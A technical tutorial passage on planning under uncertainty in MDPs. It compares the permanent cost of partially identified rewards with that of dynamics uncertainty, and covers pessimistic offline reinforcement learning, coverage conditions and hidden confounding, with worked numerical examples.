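# Reward ambiguity that more data does not remove, and dynamics uncertainty that coverage does: what pessimism costs in each case

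## The two kinds of uncertainty and what a permanent cost would be

Planning under uncertainty is the study of how an agent should act when it doesn't fully know its situation. Much of the mathematical work uses the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has states, actions, transition probabilities, also called the dynamics (the chance of each next state, given the current state and action), and a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its value is the average total reward from following it, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

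Regret is the value of the best policy under the true reward and dynamics minus the value of the policy the agent uses. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, suggests picturing it as the compensation a policymaker would owe if they had to make good every wrong decision.

An agent can be unsure about the dynamics, the reward, or both. It learns the dynamics from logged transitions, which record a state, the action someone took there and the state that followed. It often has to learn the reward from people, who can give demonstrations, which show an expert acting, or comparisons, in which a judge marks one run of states and actions as better than another. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each demonstration or comparison as a constraint on the reward. If an expert acts optimally, the true reward must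 make the expert's policy at least as good as every alternative. If a judge prefers run A to run B, the true reward must give A at least as high a total as B. The rewards that satisfy all the constraints form the feasible set. A comparison can rank any two runs, but a demonstration ranks the expert's run only against others from the same starting state, as *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) points out.

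### Planning for the worst case

A pessimistic agent keeps an uncertainty set, which contains every model it still considers possible. It judges each policy by its lowest value under any model in the set, then picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. Under this maximin value rule, the agent chooses the policy π that maximises min J_M(π), where J_M(π) is the value of π if M is the true model and the minimum is taken over every M in the set.

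*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes an agent that picks the option with the best average in its logs. An option with only a handful of samples can have the highest average by luck, even when the logs hold plenty of evidence for a better one. Ranking the options by the lower bounds of their confidence intervals guards against this.

A different worst-case rule, minimax regret, picks the policy whose highest regret over the set is lowest. For an agent that knows its model, maximising value is the same as minimising regret, because the best achievable value is a constant. With several possible models, that value differs from one model to the next, and Jiang and Xie show that the two rules can then lead to different policies. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes minimax regret as a game in which the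 agent commits to a policy and an adversary picks the reward from the set that maximises the agent's regret. An agent can also drop the worst case, put a prior probability on each member of the set and maximise the average value.

Researchers have tended to use different decision rules for different kinds of uncertainty. According to *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012), most earlier work applied maximin, either to uncertain transitions alone or to transitions and rewards together, and later work on uncertain rewards introduced minimax regret. This makes it easy to mistake an effect of the rule for an effect of the uncertainty, so a fair comparison has to apply the same rules to both kinds.

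### What more data can settle

In *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, Manski (2022) uses a distinction from econometrics that fits this problem well. It comes from Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 separated the difficulties of a finite sample from those that would remain even if the analyst knew the whole probability distribution behind the observations. More observations reduce sampling error but don't fix a failure of identification. According to Manski, only stronger assumptions or a different kind of data can do that.

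A quantity is identifiable from some kind of data if an unlimited supply of that data would determine it uniquely, and partially identifiable if the supply would only narrow it to a set of possible values. Transition probabilities are identifiable from logs wherever the relevant states and actions keep appearing as more data is collected, a condition called coverage. However, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) observe in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that two reward functions may produce exactly the same expert behaviour, in which case no number of demonstrations can tell them apart. Similarly, no number of comparisons can distinguish two reward functions that rank all runs the same way.

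Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Potential shaping, for example, adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a whole run the additions cancel, except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so the optimal policies stay the same. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved this for every MDP in 1999. More generally, Skalse and colleagues count ambiguity as harmless for a given task if every reward that fits the data yields the same answer to that task.

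The permanent cost of an uncertainty is the regret that remains as data of the given kind grow without limit. Whether an uncertainty has such a cost depends on whether the data can identify the unknown, on the task and, less obviously, on the rule the agent follows.

### A gamble with unknown odds

Suppose an agent must choose between a sure payoff of 0.4 and a gamble that pays 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The agent knows what every outcome is worth but not the chance of winning. That chance is 0.6, so the gamble is better by 0.2 on average. The agent has logs of n earlier plays.

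Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true mean, gives an interval around the observed frequency that contains the true chance with probability at least 95%. Its half-width is √(ln(2/0.05)/(2n)), or roughly 1.36/√n. The pessimist values the gamble at the bottom of that interval.

With six wins in 10 plays, the half-width is 0.43, so the pessimist values the gamble at 0.17. It takes the sure 0.4 instead, and its regret is 0.2. With 27 wins in 45 plays, it values the gamble at 0.398, just below the sure 0.4. With 30 wins in 50, the value is 0.408, so the pessimist gambles and its regret falls to 0. If the observed frequency stays at 0.6, the switch comes at about n = 47. In practice the observed frequency varies from sample to sample, so at that point the pessimist would gamble only about half the time. By 200 plays, it refuses only if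 the observed frequency drops below 0.496, which is three standard deviations below the true value of 0.6.

The example assumes that the pessimist first uses the logs to rule out implausible odds, then plans for the worst of those that remain. A stricter pessimist would judge each rule before seeing any logs, by its lowest average payoff across all possible chances of winning. That agent never gambles, however large n is, because under any rule that gambles when the logs look good enough, some low chance of winning would occasionally produce a lucky streak and pull the average payoff below 0.4. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove a general result of this type, in which the maximin rule keeps the status quo whatever the data show. Manski adds that classical decision theory doesn't justify ruling out states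 of the world just because they fall outside a confidence interval. So pessimism about dynamics avoids a permanent loss because the agent accepts a small chance (here up to 5%) that the truth lies outside its set.

Now suppose the true chance of winning is 0.2, so the sure payoff is the right choice. An agent that trusts the observed frequency will see three or more wins in five plays about 6% of the time, and will gamble when it does. With five plays, the pessimist never gambles. Pessimism therefore protects against this mistake, but the advantage shrinks with more data, because with a few hundred logs the trusting agent also chooses correctly.

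### A goal with unknown worth

In this example, the agent instead knows the dynamics fully but not the reward. It can reach a goal, X, with certainty, and it has watched an expert choose X over nothing every time. Getting nothing is worth 0, and no outcome is worth more than 1. The first demonstration establishes that X is worth at least 0, so its value could be anywhere from 0 to 1. A thousandth demonstration imposes the same constraint, so it doesn't narrow the range.

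While the agent faces the same choice as the expert, this doesn't matter, because taking X is optimal under every reward in the feasible set. It matters when the options change and the agent must choose between X and a guaranteed 0.4. Suppose X is actually worth 0.6.

Maximin value selects the sure option because 0.4 exceeds the worst case for X, which is 0. This choice loses 0.2, and no number of further demonstrations will change it.

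Under minimax regret, the agent randomises. If it picks X with probability q, its regret is at most 0.4q when X is worthless and at most 0.6(1 − q) when X is worth 1. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at q = 0.6, which gives a worst-case regret of 0.24. An agent that couldn't randomise would have to accept a worst-case regret of 0.4. Manski gives the general formula for two options and shows that the minimax-regret choice always randomises when either could be the better one. If X is truly worth 0.6, the randomising agent passes it up 40% of the time, and its expected regret is 0.08.

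An agent with a uniform prior values X at 0.5, picks it and loses nothing, but only because of its prior. If the prior's mean had been below 0.4, the agent would have taken the sure option, and the demonstrations could never have corrected that choice.

The protection pessimism gives lasts as long as the loss it can cause. If X is truly worth 0.2, the maximin agent permanently avoids a mistake that the averaging agent never corrects.

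| Rule | Chance of picking X | Regret if X is worth 0.6 | Regret if X is worth 0.2 | Worst regret over the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin value | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Minimax regret | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Average over a uniform prior | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Most reward-learning methods use none of these rules. Lazzati and Metelli note that the usual practice is to pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and plan as if it were the true one. In the example, the agent's choice would depend on whether the algorithm happened to pick a value above or below 0.4, and the user would see no sign of this in the output.

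A single comparison, which is a different kind of data, would end the problem. If a reliable judge preferred X to the sure option, the feasible set would shrink to values from 0.4 to 1. The value of X would still be only partially identified, but all three rules would pick X.

### The cost of ambiguity and the cost of pessimism

The averaging agent has the same demonstrations as the maximin agent and loses nothing, so the maximin agent's loss of 0.2 must come partly from its decision rule rather than entirely from uncertainty about the reward.

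The cost of ambiguity is the lowest worst-case regret that any rule, cautious or bold, can guarantee from the data. In the example it is 0.24. Lazzati and Metelli define the same quantity for reward learning in general and call it the uninformativeness of the feedback. The cost of pessimism is how much less a pessimistic rule earns, under the true reward and dynamics, than another rule that uses the same data, so it depends on what is true and which rule is the comparison. Against the averaging agent, it is 0.2 if X is worth 0.6 and −0.2 if X is worth 0.2, where a negative cost means the pessimistic rule did better. Against minimax regret, it is 0.12 and −0.12 in the same two cases.

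In the gamble, both costs go away as logs arrive. Before any arrive, the chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 1, the arithmetic is the same as for the hidden reward, and the cost of ambiguity is again 0.24. If the agent treats its 95% interval as certain and the observed frequency stays at 0.6, the cost falls to 0.17 after 10 plays, 0.04 after 30, and 0 after 47.

The cost of pessimism behaves in much the same way when logs are plentiful. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares three rules for choosing one of several options from a fixed set of logged payoffs: a pessimistic rule, a rule that ranks options by their average payoff, and an optimistic rule that ranks them by the top of their confidence intervals. All three have nearly the same worst-case regret, and all three find the best option once every option has enough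 samples. With fewer samples, none of them is best in every case. Pessimism does well if the logs thoroughly cover at least one good option, while optimism needs them to cover all the options worse than some good one. The condition for pessimism is easier to meet when there are many options, so pessimism will often help while samples are scarce.

Under partial identification, we can't expect any one rule to win eventually. Montiel Olea and colleagues show, for normally distributed data, that once the ambiguity can change which choice is best, every decision rule is admissible, meaning that no other rule does at least as well in all cases and better in some. The table shows the same pattern, since each rule that gains in one of the two middle columns loses in the other. So anyone who calls pessimism about rewards costly has to say which rewards they assume are the true ones, or how likely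 they think each possibility is, and which rule they would use instead.

Opocher reports that people often see minimax reasoning as weak because the distributions behind its bounds can be implausible in practice. The maximin agent's worst case also looks a little implausible here, because if X were worth nothing, an expert who chose X every time would have been indifferent. But ruling out that value alone wouldn't change the agent's decision, because a value of 0.1 leads to the same choice. The agent would need grounds for ruling out every value below 0.4, and the demonstrations rule out none of those between 0 and 0.4.

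Real problems usually mix the two difficulties. Montiel Olea and colleagues consider a government that must decide on a new policy using trial results from other countries. Let k be the most by which the effect at home could differ from the effect in the most similar country, and let σ be the standard error of that country's estimate. If k is below about 1.25σ, the minimax-regret rule is a cut-off: adopt the policy when a weighted sum of the estimates is positive. Above that threshold, no such cut-off is optimal, and the optimal rules that the paper derives leave some decisions partly to chance. Bigger trials shrink σ but not k, so if k is positive, enough data will always push the problem above the threshold, where the government has to hedge. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) has since developed approximations for cases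 where sampling noise and ambiguity are both small and neither dominates.

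## Logged transitions with a known reward

In the example of the government and the foreign trials, bigger trials eventually stopped helping because they took place somewhere else. Logs from the environment in which the agent will act don't have this problem. Offline reinforcement learning studies how to find a good policy from such logs without running new experiments. Here, the agent knows the reward and is unsure only about where its actions lead. If the logs cover a good policy, the agent's regret relative to that policy goes to zero as the logs grow, even though the agent plans for the worst.

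### Lower confidence bounds in a single state

With only one state, the agent's task is to pick an option. Each option leads to outcomes of known value with unknown odds. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) analyse a simple pessimistic rule for this problem in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. For each option a, the agent averages the payoffs from the option's n_a logged plays and subtracts a penalty of √(ln(2A/δ)/(2n_a)), where A is the number of options and δ is the chance of error the agent accepts. This gives a lower confidence bound on the option's true average, and the agent picks the option with the highest bound.

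Suppose a safe option always gives a reward of 0.5, while a risky one gives 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. The logs contain 1,000 plays of the safe option and one play of the risky option, which happened to give 1. The average rewards are 0.5 and 1, so an agent that trusts averages picks the risky option and loses 0.25 in expected reward. A pessimistic agent subtracts a penalty from each average. With δ = 0.05, the penalties are 0.05 for the safe option and 1.48 for the risky one. The lower bounds are 0.45 and −0.48, so the pessimistic agent picks the safe option.

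Bigger logs don't reliably protect the agent that picks the option with the highest average reward, because the problem may also have more options that the logs barely sample. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any log size of at least 500 plays, there is a problem in which the best option accounts for at least 91% of the plays on average and this agent still loses nearly 0.3. The pessimistic agent's loss in such problems shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the total number of plays. These results are compatible with Xiao and colleagues' finding that pessimistic and averaging rules have nearly the same worst-case regret, because that worst case includes logs that barely sample the best option, and no rule does well with those.

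With probability at least 1 − δ, every option's true average lies within its penalty of the logged average. When that happens, the option the agent picks is worth at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the best option's lower bound because the agent picks the option with the highest one. So the agent loses at most the gap between the best option's true average and its lower bound, and this gap is at most twice the best option's penalty. Errors about the other options don't affect this limit, however large they are.

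### Penalties over many steps

In a problem with many states, an agent that knew the dynamics could find the best policy by value iteration. It would start with a rough value V(s) for every state and repeatedly improve it by looking one step ahead. The pessimistic version replaces the transition probabilities with P̂, the frequencies in the logs, and subtracts a penalty b(s, a) that is larger for state-action pairs with fewer logs:

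Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) − b(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) ← the highest Q(s, a) over all actions a

Here r is the reward, Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in state s, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In the algorithm of Rashidinejad and colleagues, the penalty is 1/(1 − γ) times √(L/n(s, a)), where n(s, a) is the number of times that pair appears in the logs and L is a logarithmic term. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the largest total reward when each step's reward is at most 1, so a mistake about the next state could reduce the total by at most that amount.

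Because each update uses the values of later states, a penalty on a state-action pair also lowers the value of every action that tends to lead to it. The agent can therefore steer away from poorly logged pairs several steps before it would reach them.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) explains what the penalty does by splitting an agent's regret into parts. One part comes from estimation errors along the optimal policy's path, and another from errors along the path of the policy the agent picks. Imperfect optimisation could add more, but it adds nothing if the agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value. Errors on the agent's own path are harder to control because the agent chose its policy using the same logs that produced them, so it tends to end up where the errors make values look too high. The paper calls this spurious correlation.

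If the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error at every pair, the agent never overrates its own policy, and errors on its own path can't add to its regret. What remains is at most

2 × the expected sum of the penalties along the optimal policy's path,

where the expectation is over the states that the optimal policy would actually visit. This result needs no assumption about how well the logs cover anything. If they cover the optimal policy's path badly, the penalties there are large and the bound is weak. The person who collected the logs may also have chosen actions in any way at all, even adversarially, as long as the recorded rewards and next states came from the real environment.

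### Planning over a set of models

*Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) also applies pessimism to whole models of the environment. The agent starts with a class of candidate transition models and finds the one that makes the logs most likely. It keeps every candidate whose predictions are close to that model's on the logged pairs, where the permitted average squared distance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. It then applies the maximin value rule, with the remaining models as its uncertainty set.

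The proof from the single-state case also works here. If the true model is in the set, the true value of the agent's policy is at least its lowest value over the set, which is at least the lowest value of any other policy. So the agent's policy falls short of another policy by at most the gap between that other policy's true value and its lowest value over the set.

Jiang and Xie compare this with work on robust MDPs, where researchers also maximise the lowest value over a set of models. Those researchers usually take the set as given and look for efficient ways to compute the policy. In offline learning, building the set is part of the problem, and the aim is to prove how well the resulting policy does in the real environment.

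### How well the logs must cover a policy

All three methods need accurate estimates only for the state-action pairs that a good policy visits. The single-policy concentrability coefficient, C, is the usual measure of whether the logs allow such estimates. Let d(s, a) be the share of its time that policy π spends on the pair (s, a), with later steps discounted, and let μ(s, a) be the pair's share of the logs. C is the largest value of d(s, a)/μ(s, a) over all pairs. If π spends 10% of its time on a pair that makes up 1% of the logs, C is at least 10. C equals 1 when the logs have the same mix of pairs as π, and it is infinite if π visits a pair that can never appear in the logs.

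All-policy coverage is a much stronger condition, because it requires C to be reasonably small for every policy the agent might consider. Jiang and Xie give the example of a tree in which each sequence of actions leads to a different place. With two actions and 20 steps, there are 2²⁰ paths, or just over a million. They can't all make up a large share of the logs, so C must be a million or more for at least one path, even though the logs can easily cover one good path.

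The standard guarantee without pessimism depends on the largest C over all policies, because any badly estimated policy could look attractive. Pessimism makes the guarantee depend only on the C of the policy with which the agent is compared, so the agent can learn from much narrower logs.

### How fast regret falls

The table gives upper bounds on regret, omitting constants and most logarithmic factors. S is the number of states, A the number of actions and n the number of logged transitions. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective length of the problem, because rewards much further away count for little.

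| Result | Setting | Upper bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Rashidinejad and colleagues | Finite number of states | √(S·C / ((1 − γ)⁵ n)) |
| Uehara and Sun | Finite numbers of states and actions | √(S²·A·C / ((1 − γ)⁴ n)) |
| Uehara and Sun | A list of M candidate models | √(C′·ln M / ((1 − γ)⁴ n)) |
| Jin and colleagues | Dynamics and reward linear in d known features, H steps, K logged runs | √(d³·H⁴ / K) |

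All four bounds halve when the amount of logged data quadruples. Rashidinejad et al. and Jin et al. allow for noisy rewards that the agent must also estimate from the logs, but their upper bounds still hold when the agent knows the reward.

The bounds in the last two rows don't contain the number of states, so they can apply to very large problems. In Uehara and Sun's bound for a list of models, C′ compares how wrong a candidate model can be on the good policy's path with how wrong it is on the logs. C′ is never larger than C and can be much smaller, because one log may provide information about many similar states. Similarly, in Jin and colleagues' linear bound, the penalty for a state-action pair is small if the logs contain many pairs with similar features, even if that exact pair never occurs. This bound depends on the coverage of the optimal policy through the omitted constant.

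A lower bound gives the regret that no algorithm can avoid in the hardest problem of a given type. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, describes the theorist's job as closing the gap between the two, by finding better algorithms or harder problems. For a finite number of states, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a lower bound of about

√(S(C − 1) / ((1 − γ)³ n)) + S / ((1 − γ)² n).

When C is well above 1, this bound depends on S, C and n in the same way as the upper bound. The two differ only in the power of 1/(1 − γ). For a given regret, the numbers of logged transitions they imply differ by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ is 0.99.

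Rashidinejad and colleagues suspected that their penalty was the cause, because it allows for the widest possible variation in outcomes even where the logs show little. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) confirmed this in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*. With a penalty based on the observed variance, pessimistic value iteration needs about S·C/((1 − γ)³ε²) transitions to reduce regret to ε, where C is defined slightly differently. This number matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. For linear problems, Jin and colleagues show that their method is optimal up to factors of d and H.

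These lower bounds apply to bold agents as well as cautious ones. So in the hardest problems with a given level of coverage, most of the pessimist's regret comes from limited data, and a different decision rule couldn't avoid it.

The lower bound also contains C − 1 rather than C. If an expert produced nearly all the logs, C is close to 1 and the first term almost disappears. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that their algorithm's regret then falls as 1/n, much faster than 1/√n. An agent with such logs could also ignore rewards and copy the most common action in each state. This works very well when there is only one state and the best action makes up more than half of the plays. With several states, however, for every C between 1 and 2 there is a problem in which copying still loses at least C − 1 with unlimited logs, because the most common action is wrong in some states. The pessimistic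 agent avoids this loss because it uses the known rewards.

### A two-stage example

An agent can take a sure payoff at the start or try a route to a goal worth 1. The route has two stages, which succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9, and a failure at either stage ends the run with no payoff. Without discounting, the route's expected value is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The agent knows all the payoffs but must learn the two probabilities from n logged attempts at each stage.

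With a penalty of b = 1.48/√n per stage, both estimates are within b of the true probabilities with probability at least 95%. If the observed frequencies equal the true probabilities, the agent, working backwards, values the second stage at 0.9 − b and the whole route at 0.8(0.9 − b) − b = 0.72 − 1.8b. The coefficient is 1.8 because the route always goes through stage one and reaches stage two 80% of the time.

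The agent turns down the route if the sure payoff is higher than this. Its regret is largest, at about 1.8b, when the sure payoff is only just higher. If each observed frequency is instead too low by b, the largest error the penalties allow for, the agent values the route at (0.8 − b)(0.9 − 2b) − b, and its regret can reach 3.5b − 2b². This is slightly below the guaranteed limit of 3.6b, which is twice the penalties along the route.

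| Logs per stage | Agent's value for the route (true value 0.72) | Largest regret, accurate frequencies | Largest regret, unlucky frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.454 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| 400 | 0.587 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 1,600 | 0.653 | 0.067 | 0.13 |
| 6,400 | 0.687 | 0.033 | 0.064 |

The 1/√n rate describes regret when the sure payoff is the one that maximizes it at each n, and that payoff moves closer to 0.72 as the logs grow. When the sure payoff is fixed, regret falls more abruptly. If the sure payoff is 0.5 and the observed frequencies stay accurate, the agent loses 0.22 until it has 147 logs per stage, and nothing after that.

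C for the route also depends on how the logs are split between the two stages. With an equal split, C is 1.1. If only 1% of the logs came from stage two, C would be 44, and the agent would need 50 times as many logs in total to learn about that stage as well as with an equal split.

### What the guarantee promises

The pessimistic agent is sure to do nearly as well as the best policy that the logs cover, which may not be the best overall. Uehara and Sun's guarantee applies to every covered policy at once, including policies whose actions depend on the whole history. With few logs, an agent may match only a mediocre policy that the logs cover well. As the logs grow, it can match better policies that appear in them less often. If the logs never cover the optimal policy, part of the regret may be permanent.

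When the logs do cover the optimal policy, the loss from pessimism disappears along with the regret, because no rule can earn more reward than the optimal policy. The small chance that the truth lies outside the confidence bounds needn't cause a permanent loss either. Rashidinejad and colleagues set this chance to 1/n, so it shrinks as logs arrive. This makes the penalty slightly larger, which adds only a logarithmic factor to the regret.

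Uehara and Sun also study an agent that uses no explicit pessimism penalty but can still learn a near-optimal policy from logs with partial coverage. The agent starts with a prior over models, repeatedly draws a model from its updated beliefs, and improves its policy a little for each draw. Its guarantee holds on average over the prior, though, so it is weaker than a worst-case guarantee if the prior is badly wrong.

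A milder form of caution is to maximise the agent's worst-case improvement over a reference policy, as in work by Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) that Jiang and Xie describe. As long as the true model is in the set, the agent never does worse than the reference. Someone who already has a working system might find this guarantee more useful than a high worst-case value.

### Assumptions and open problems

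Uehara and Sun's guarantee assumes a realizable model class, meaning the true dynamics are among the candidates. If they aren't, a policy's lowest value over the set may be higher than its real value, and the proof's first step fails. With few states, the agent can avoid this by allowing every possible set of transition probabilities. In a large problem it has to restrict the class, and more logs won't necessarily correct a bad restriction.

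Many algorithms for large problems approximate the value function directly instead of learning a model. Jiang and Xie show in their survey that this brings new difficulties. In an example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), a standard method fails to converge even with infinite data and a simple family of functions that contains the right one. Each step of the method fits a target computed from its previous estimate, and the family may not contain that target. Theorists often rule this out by assuming Bellman completeness, which requires that a one-step update of any function in the family also belongs to the family. This assumption is awkward because adding functions to a family can break it.

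Weaker assumptions don't always suffice. Che lists several combinations of assumptions for which theorists have proved either that some algorithm works with a reasonable amount of data or that none does. Suppose the family contains the value function of every policy and the logs cover every policy. Then some algorithm works if the logs record complete runs of some policy, but individual transitions drawn separately aren't enough in general. These negative results show that even with good coverage, an agent can need far more logs than anyone could collect. They don't establish a permanent loss, because they concern the amount of data needed.

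According to Jiang and Xie, the methods with the best guarantees are hard to use with neural networks. Pessimistic value iteration needs a reliable error bar for every state-action pair. Linear models provide one, but the usual shortcuts for neural networks lose the guarantee. Searching for the worst case over a whole set needs no separate error bars but is a difficult optimisation problem. A common substitute is to penalise the agent for choosing actions that differ from those in the logs, but Jiang and Xie warn that the usual form of this penalty is too weak to keep the agent where the logs have good coverage. Even choosing between two candidate value functions using only the logs is difficult without further assumptions, which makes these methods hard to tune.

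Finally, the results assume that the logs record everything that affects both the logged actions and what happened next. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers logs that come from several environments but don't record which one each run came from. Pessimistic value iteration then converges to the best policy for the average of the environments, and that policy may not be good in any particular one.

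## Logs that never settle the dynamics

The guarantees for pessimistic planning from logs require that the logs cover a good policy, that they record whatever influenced both the actions and the outcomes, and that the uncertainty set shrink as more logs arrive. If any of these conditions fails, an agent that knows its reward perfectly can still suffer a permanent loss, much like the agent that could never learn what X was worth.

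### Regions the logs never enter

The two-stage route from the previous section is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the alternative is a sure payoff of 0.5. Suppose everyone who produced the logs turned back after stage one. Even unlimited logs would then establish only the 0.8 chance of success at stage one, and the chance at stage two could be anything from 0 to 1. The maximin agent therefore values the route at 0 and takes the sure payoff, losing 0.22 on average.

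An agent with a uniform prior over the second-stage chance values the route at 0.4 and makes the same choice as a pessimistic agent, so pessimism isn't really the cause. A minimax-regret agent takes the route 37.5% of the time, which limits its worst-case regret to 0.19, the lowest any rule can guarantee.

Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, bound the regret without assuming anything about what the logs cover. They consider runs of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Their proof uses a fictitious environment in which any state-action pair missing from the logs pays nothing and leads to a dead end, which also pays nothing for the rest of the run. With enough logs, the regret of their pessimistic algorithm is, with high probability, at most

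Σ p_h + c Σ d_h(s, a) √(Var_h(s, a)·L / (n·μ_h(s, a))) + a term of order H³/(n·m).

In the first sum, p_h is the probability that the optimal policy has reached the dead end by step h, where h runs from 2 to H + 1. The sum is the expected number of steps left when the optimal policy first does something the logs don't contain, including that step. The reward at each step is at most 1, so the sum is also an upper bound on the reward that could lie beyond the logs.

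The second sum covers the steps and pairs that the logging policy can reach. d_h(s, a) is the chance that the optimal policy visits the pair at step h without having left the logged region, μ_h(s, a) is the chance that the logging policy visits it at that step, and n is the number of logged runs. Var_h(s, a) is the variance of the sum of the reward and the next state's value, so pairs with predictable outcomes add little. L is a logarithmic factor, and c is a constant. In the last term, m is the smallest positive μ_h(s, a).

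The first sum is the only one that doesn't shrink as n grows. It is 0 if the logs cover an optimal policy, and it never exceeds H. In the two-stage example it is 0.8, because the optimal policy reaches stage two 80% of the time with one step left. The agent actually loses only 0.22, because stage two sometimes fails and the agent has a decent alternative.

An earlier bound has a looser constant. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) excludes every state-action pair whose estimated share of the logs is below a threshold b, and counts the future value of excluded pairs as 0. Yin and Wang report the resulting constant gap as V_max·ε/(1 − γ), where V_max is the highest value any policy could have and ε is the share of its time that the comparison policy spends on excluded pairs. With rewards of up to 1 per step and γ = 0.99,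 V_max is 100, so an ε of 0.05 gives a gap of 500. No agent can lose more than 100 in that problem, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below 0.01.

These are upper limits, and the real loss may be 0. The unlogged region may contain nothing better than what the logs cover, or the agent's model class may link unlogged pairs to similar logged ones.

Exploration would remove the gap. With stage one already settled, about 30 attempts at stage two, succeeding at the usual rate, would be enough for the pessimist to prefer the route over the sure 0.5. But the pessimist takes the sure payoff every time, so its own runs never add data about stage two. Someone has to decide to explore even though the agent values the route less, and that may be hard to justify. In the medical records that Liu and colleagues give as an example, some treatments may be rare or absent for certain conditions because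 the prognosis was poor.

### Hidden variables behind the logged actions

Logs can also cover every action thoroughly and still fail to identify the dynamics. Suppose a clinic has logs of 1,000 patients, half given treatment A and half treatment B. On A, 60% recovered, and on B, 50% did. If the doctors' choices were unrelated to the patients' prospects, A raises the probability of recovery by 0.1 relative to B.

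But perhaps the doctors could see how ill each patient was, didn't write it down, and mostly gave A to the mild cases. The following numbers would produce exactly the same logs:

| Patients | Given A | Recovered on A | Given B | Recovered on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (unrecorded) | 400 | 280 (70%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Severe (unrecorded) | 100 | 20 (20%) | 400 | 160 (40%) |
| All, as logged | 500 | 300 (60%) | 500 | 250 (50%) |

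In this second world, B is better for both groups. Overall, 45% of patients would recover if all received A, and 65% if all received B. Data from a million more patients would only confirm the bottom row, which fits both worlds.

The pessimistic algorithms of the previous section do badly here. Their penalties shrink as logs arrive, so the agent becomes confident that A is better, and in the second world it permanently loses 0.2. It rules out the true dynamics there because it treats sampling error as the only source of uncertainty. A maximin agent that kept both worlds in its set would choose B, whose lowest value is 0.5, compared with 0.45 for A. It would permanently lose 0.1 if the first world were real.

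Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, call each such explanation a compatible world. It consists of a hidden variable with its distribution, a logging policy, transition probabilities and rewards, which together reproduce the distribution of the logged runs. They then split the variance of an action's estimated value into three parts:

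- Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness of the environment itself.
- Epistemic uncertainty comes from having finite data, and shrinks as the data grow.
- Delphic uncertainty is the variance between compatible worlds, after averaging out the other two within each world.

A is worth 0.6 in one of the clinic's two worlds and 0.45 in the other. If the agent gives the worlds equal weight, the delphic variance is 0.0056 however many patients the logs contain. The equal weights are a prior that the logs can't correct.

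In practice, Pace and colleagues train several world models with different priors and architectures and measure the variance of each action's value across them. They subtract a multiple of this variance from the value estimates of Conservative Q-Learning, a standard pessimistic algorithm. The penalty steers the agent away from actions whose values vary most across the models. It wouldn't help in the clinic, where the values of A and B differ by the same amount between the two worlds, so the penalties cancel and the agent still picks A. There is also no guarantee that any of the trained models is close to the true world.

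They first tested it on simulated sepsis patients whose logs omit whether they have diabetes. More data didn't reduce the estimated delphic uncertainty, but stronger confounding raised it. It was highest for vasopressors, which raise blood pressure and were the only treatment whose effects diabetes confounded.

A second test used records of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays. The researchers deleted up to 14 recorded variables from the training data and later used them to score the learned policies. In the table, confounding strength is the largest ratio between an action's probabilities under two values of the hidden variables. Higher scores are better.

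| Deleted variables | Confounding strength | Copying the clinicians | Conservative Q-Learning | With delphic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 65.4 ± 0.5 | 68.2 ± 0.7 | 67.6 ± 1.1 |
| Surgical status | 3.2 | 64.3 ± 0.5 | 67.4 ± 0.7 | 66.8 ± 1.1 |
| Age | 48.2 | 64.7 ± 0.5 | 64.4 ± 0.8 | 66.5 ± 0.9 |
| All 14 | about 200 | 59.6 ± 0.8 | 59.3 ± 0.9 | 62.2 ± 1.0 |

The penalty makes little difference when confounding is weak and helps when it is strong. Even with the penalty, the score is more than five points below the score with nothing deleted. Part of that drop would occur even without confounding, because a policy that can't see a patient's age can't adjust to it. The scores also can't correct for factors the hospital never recorded.

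### Putting a limit on the confounding

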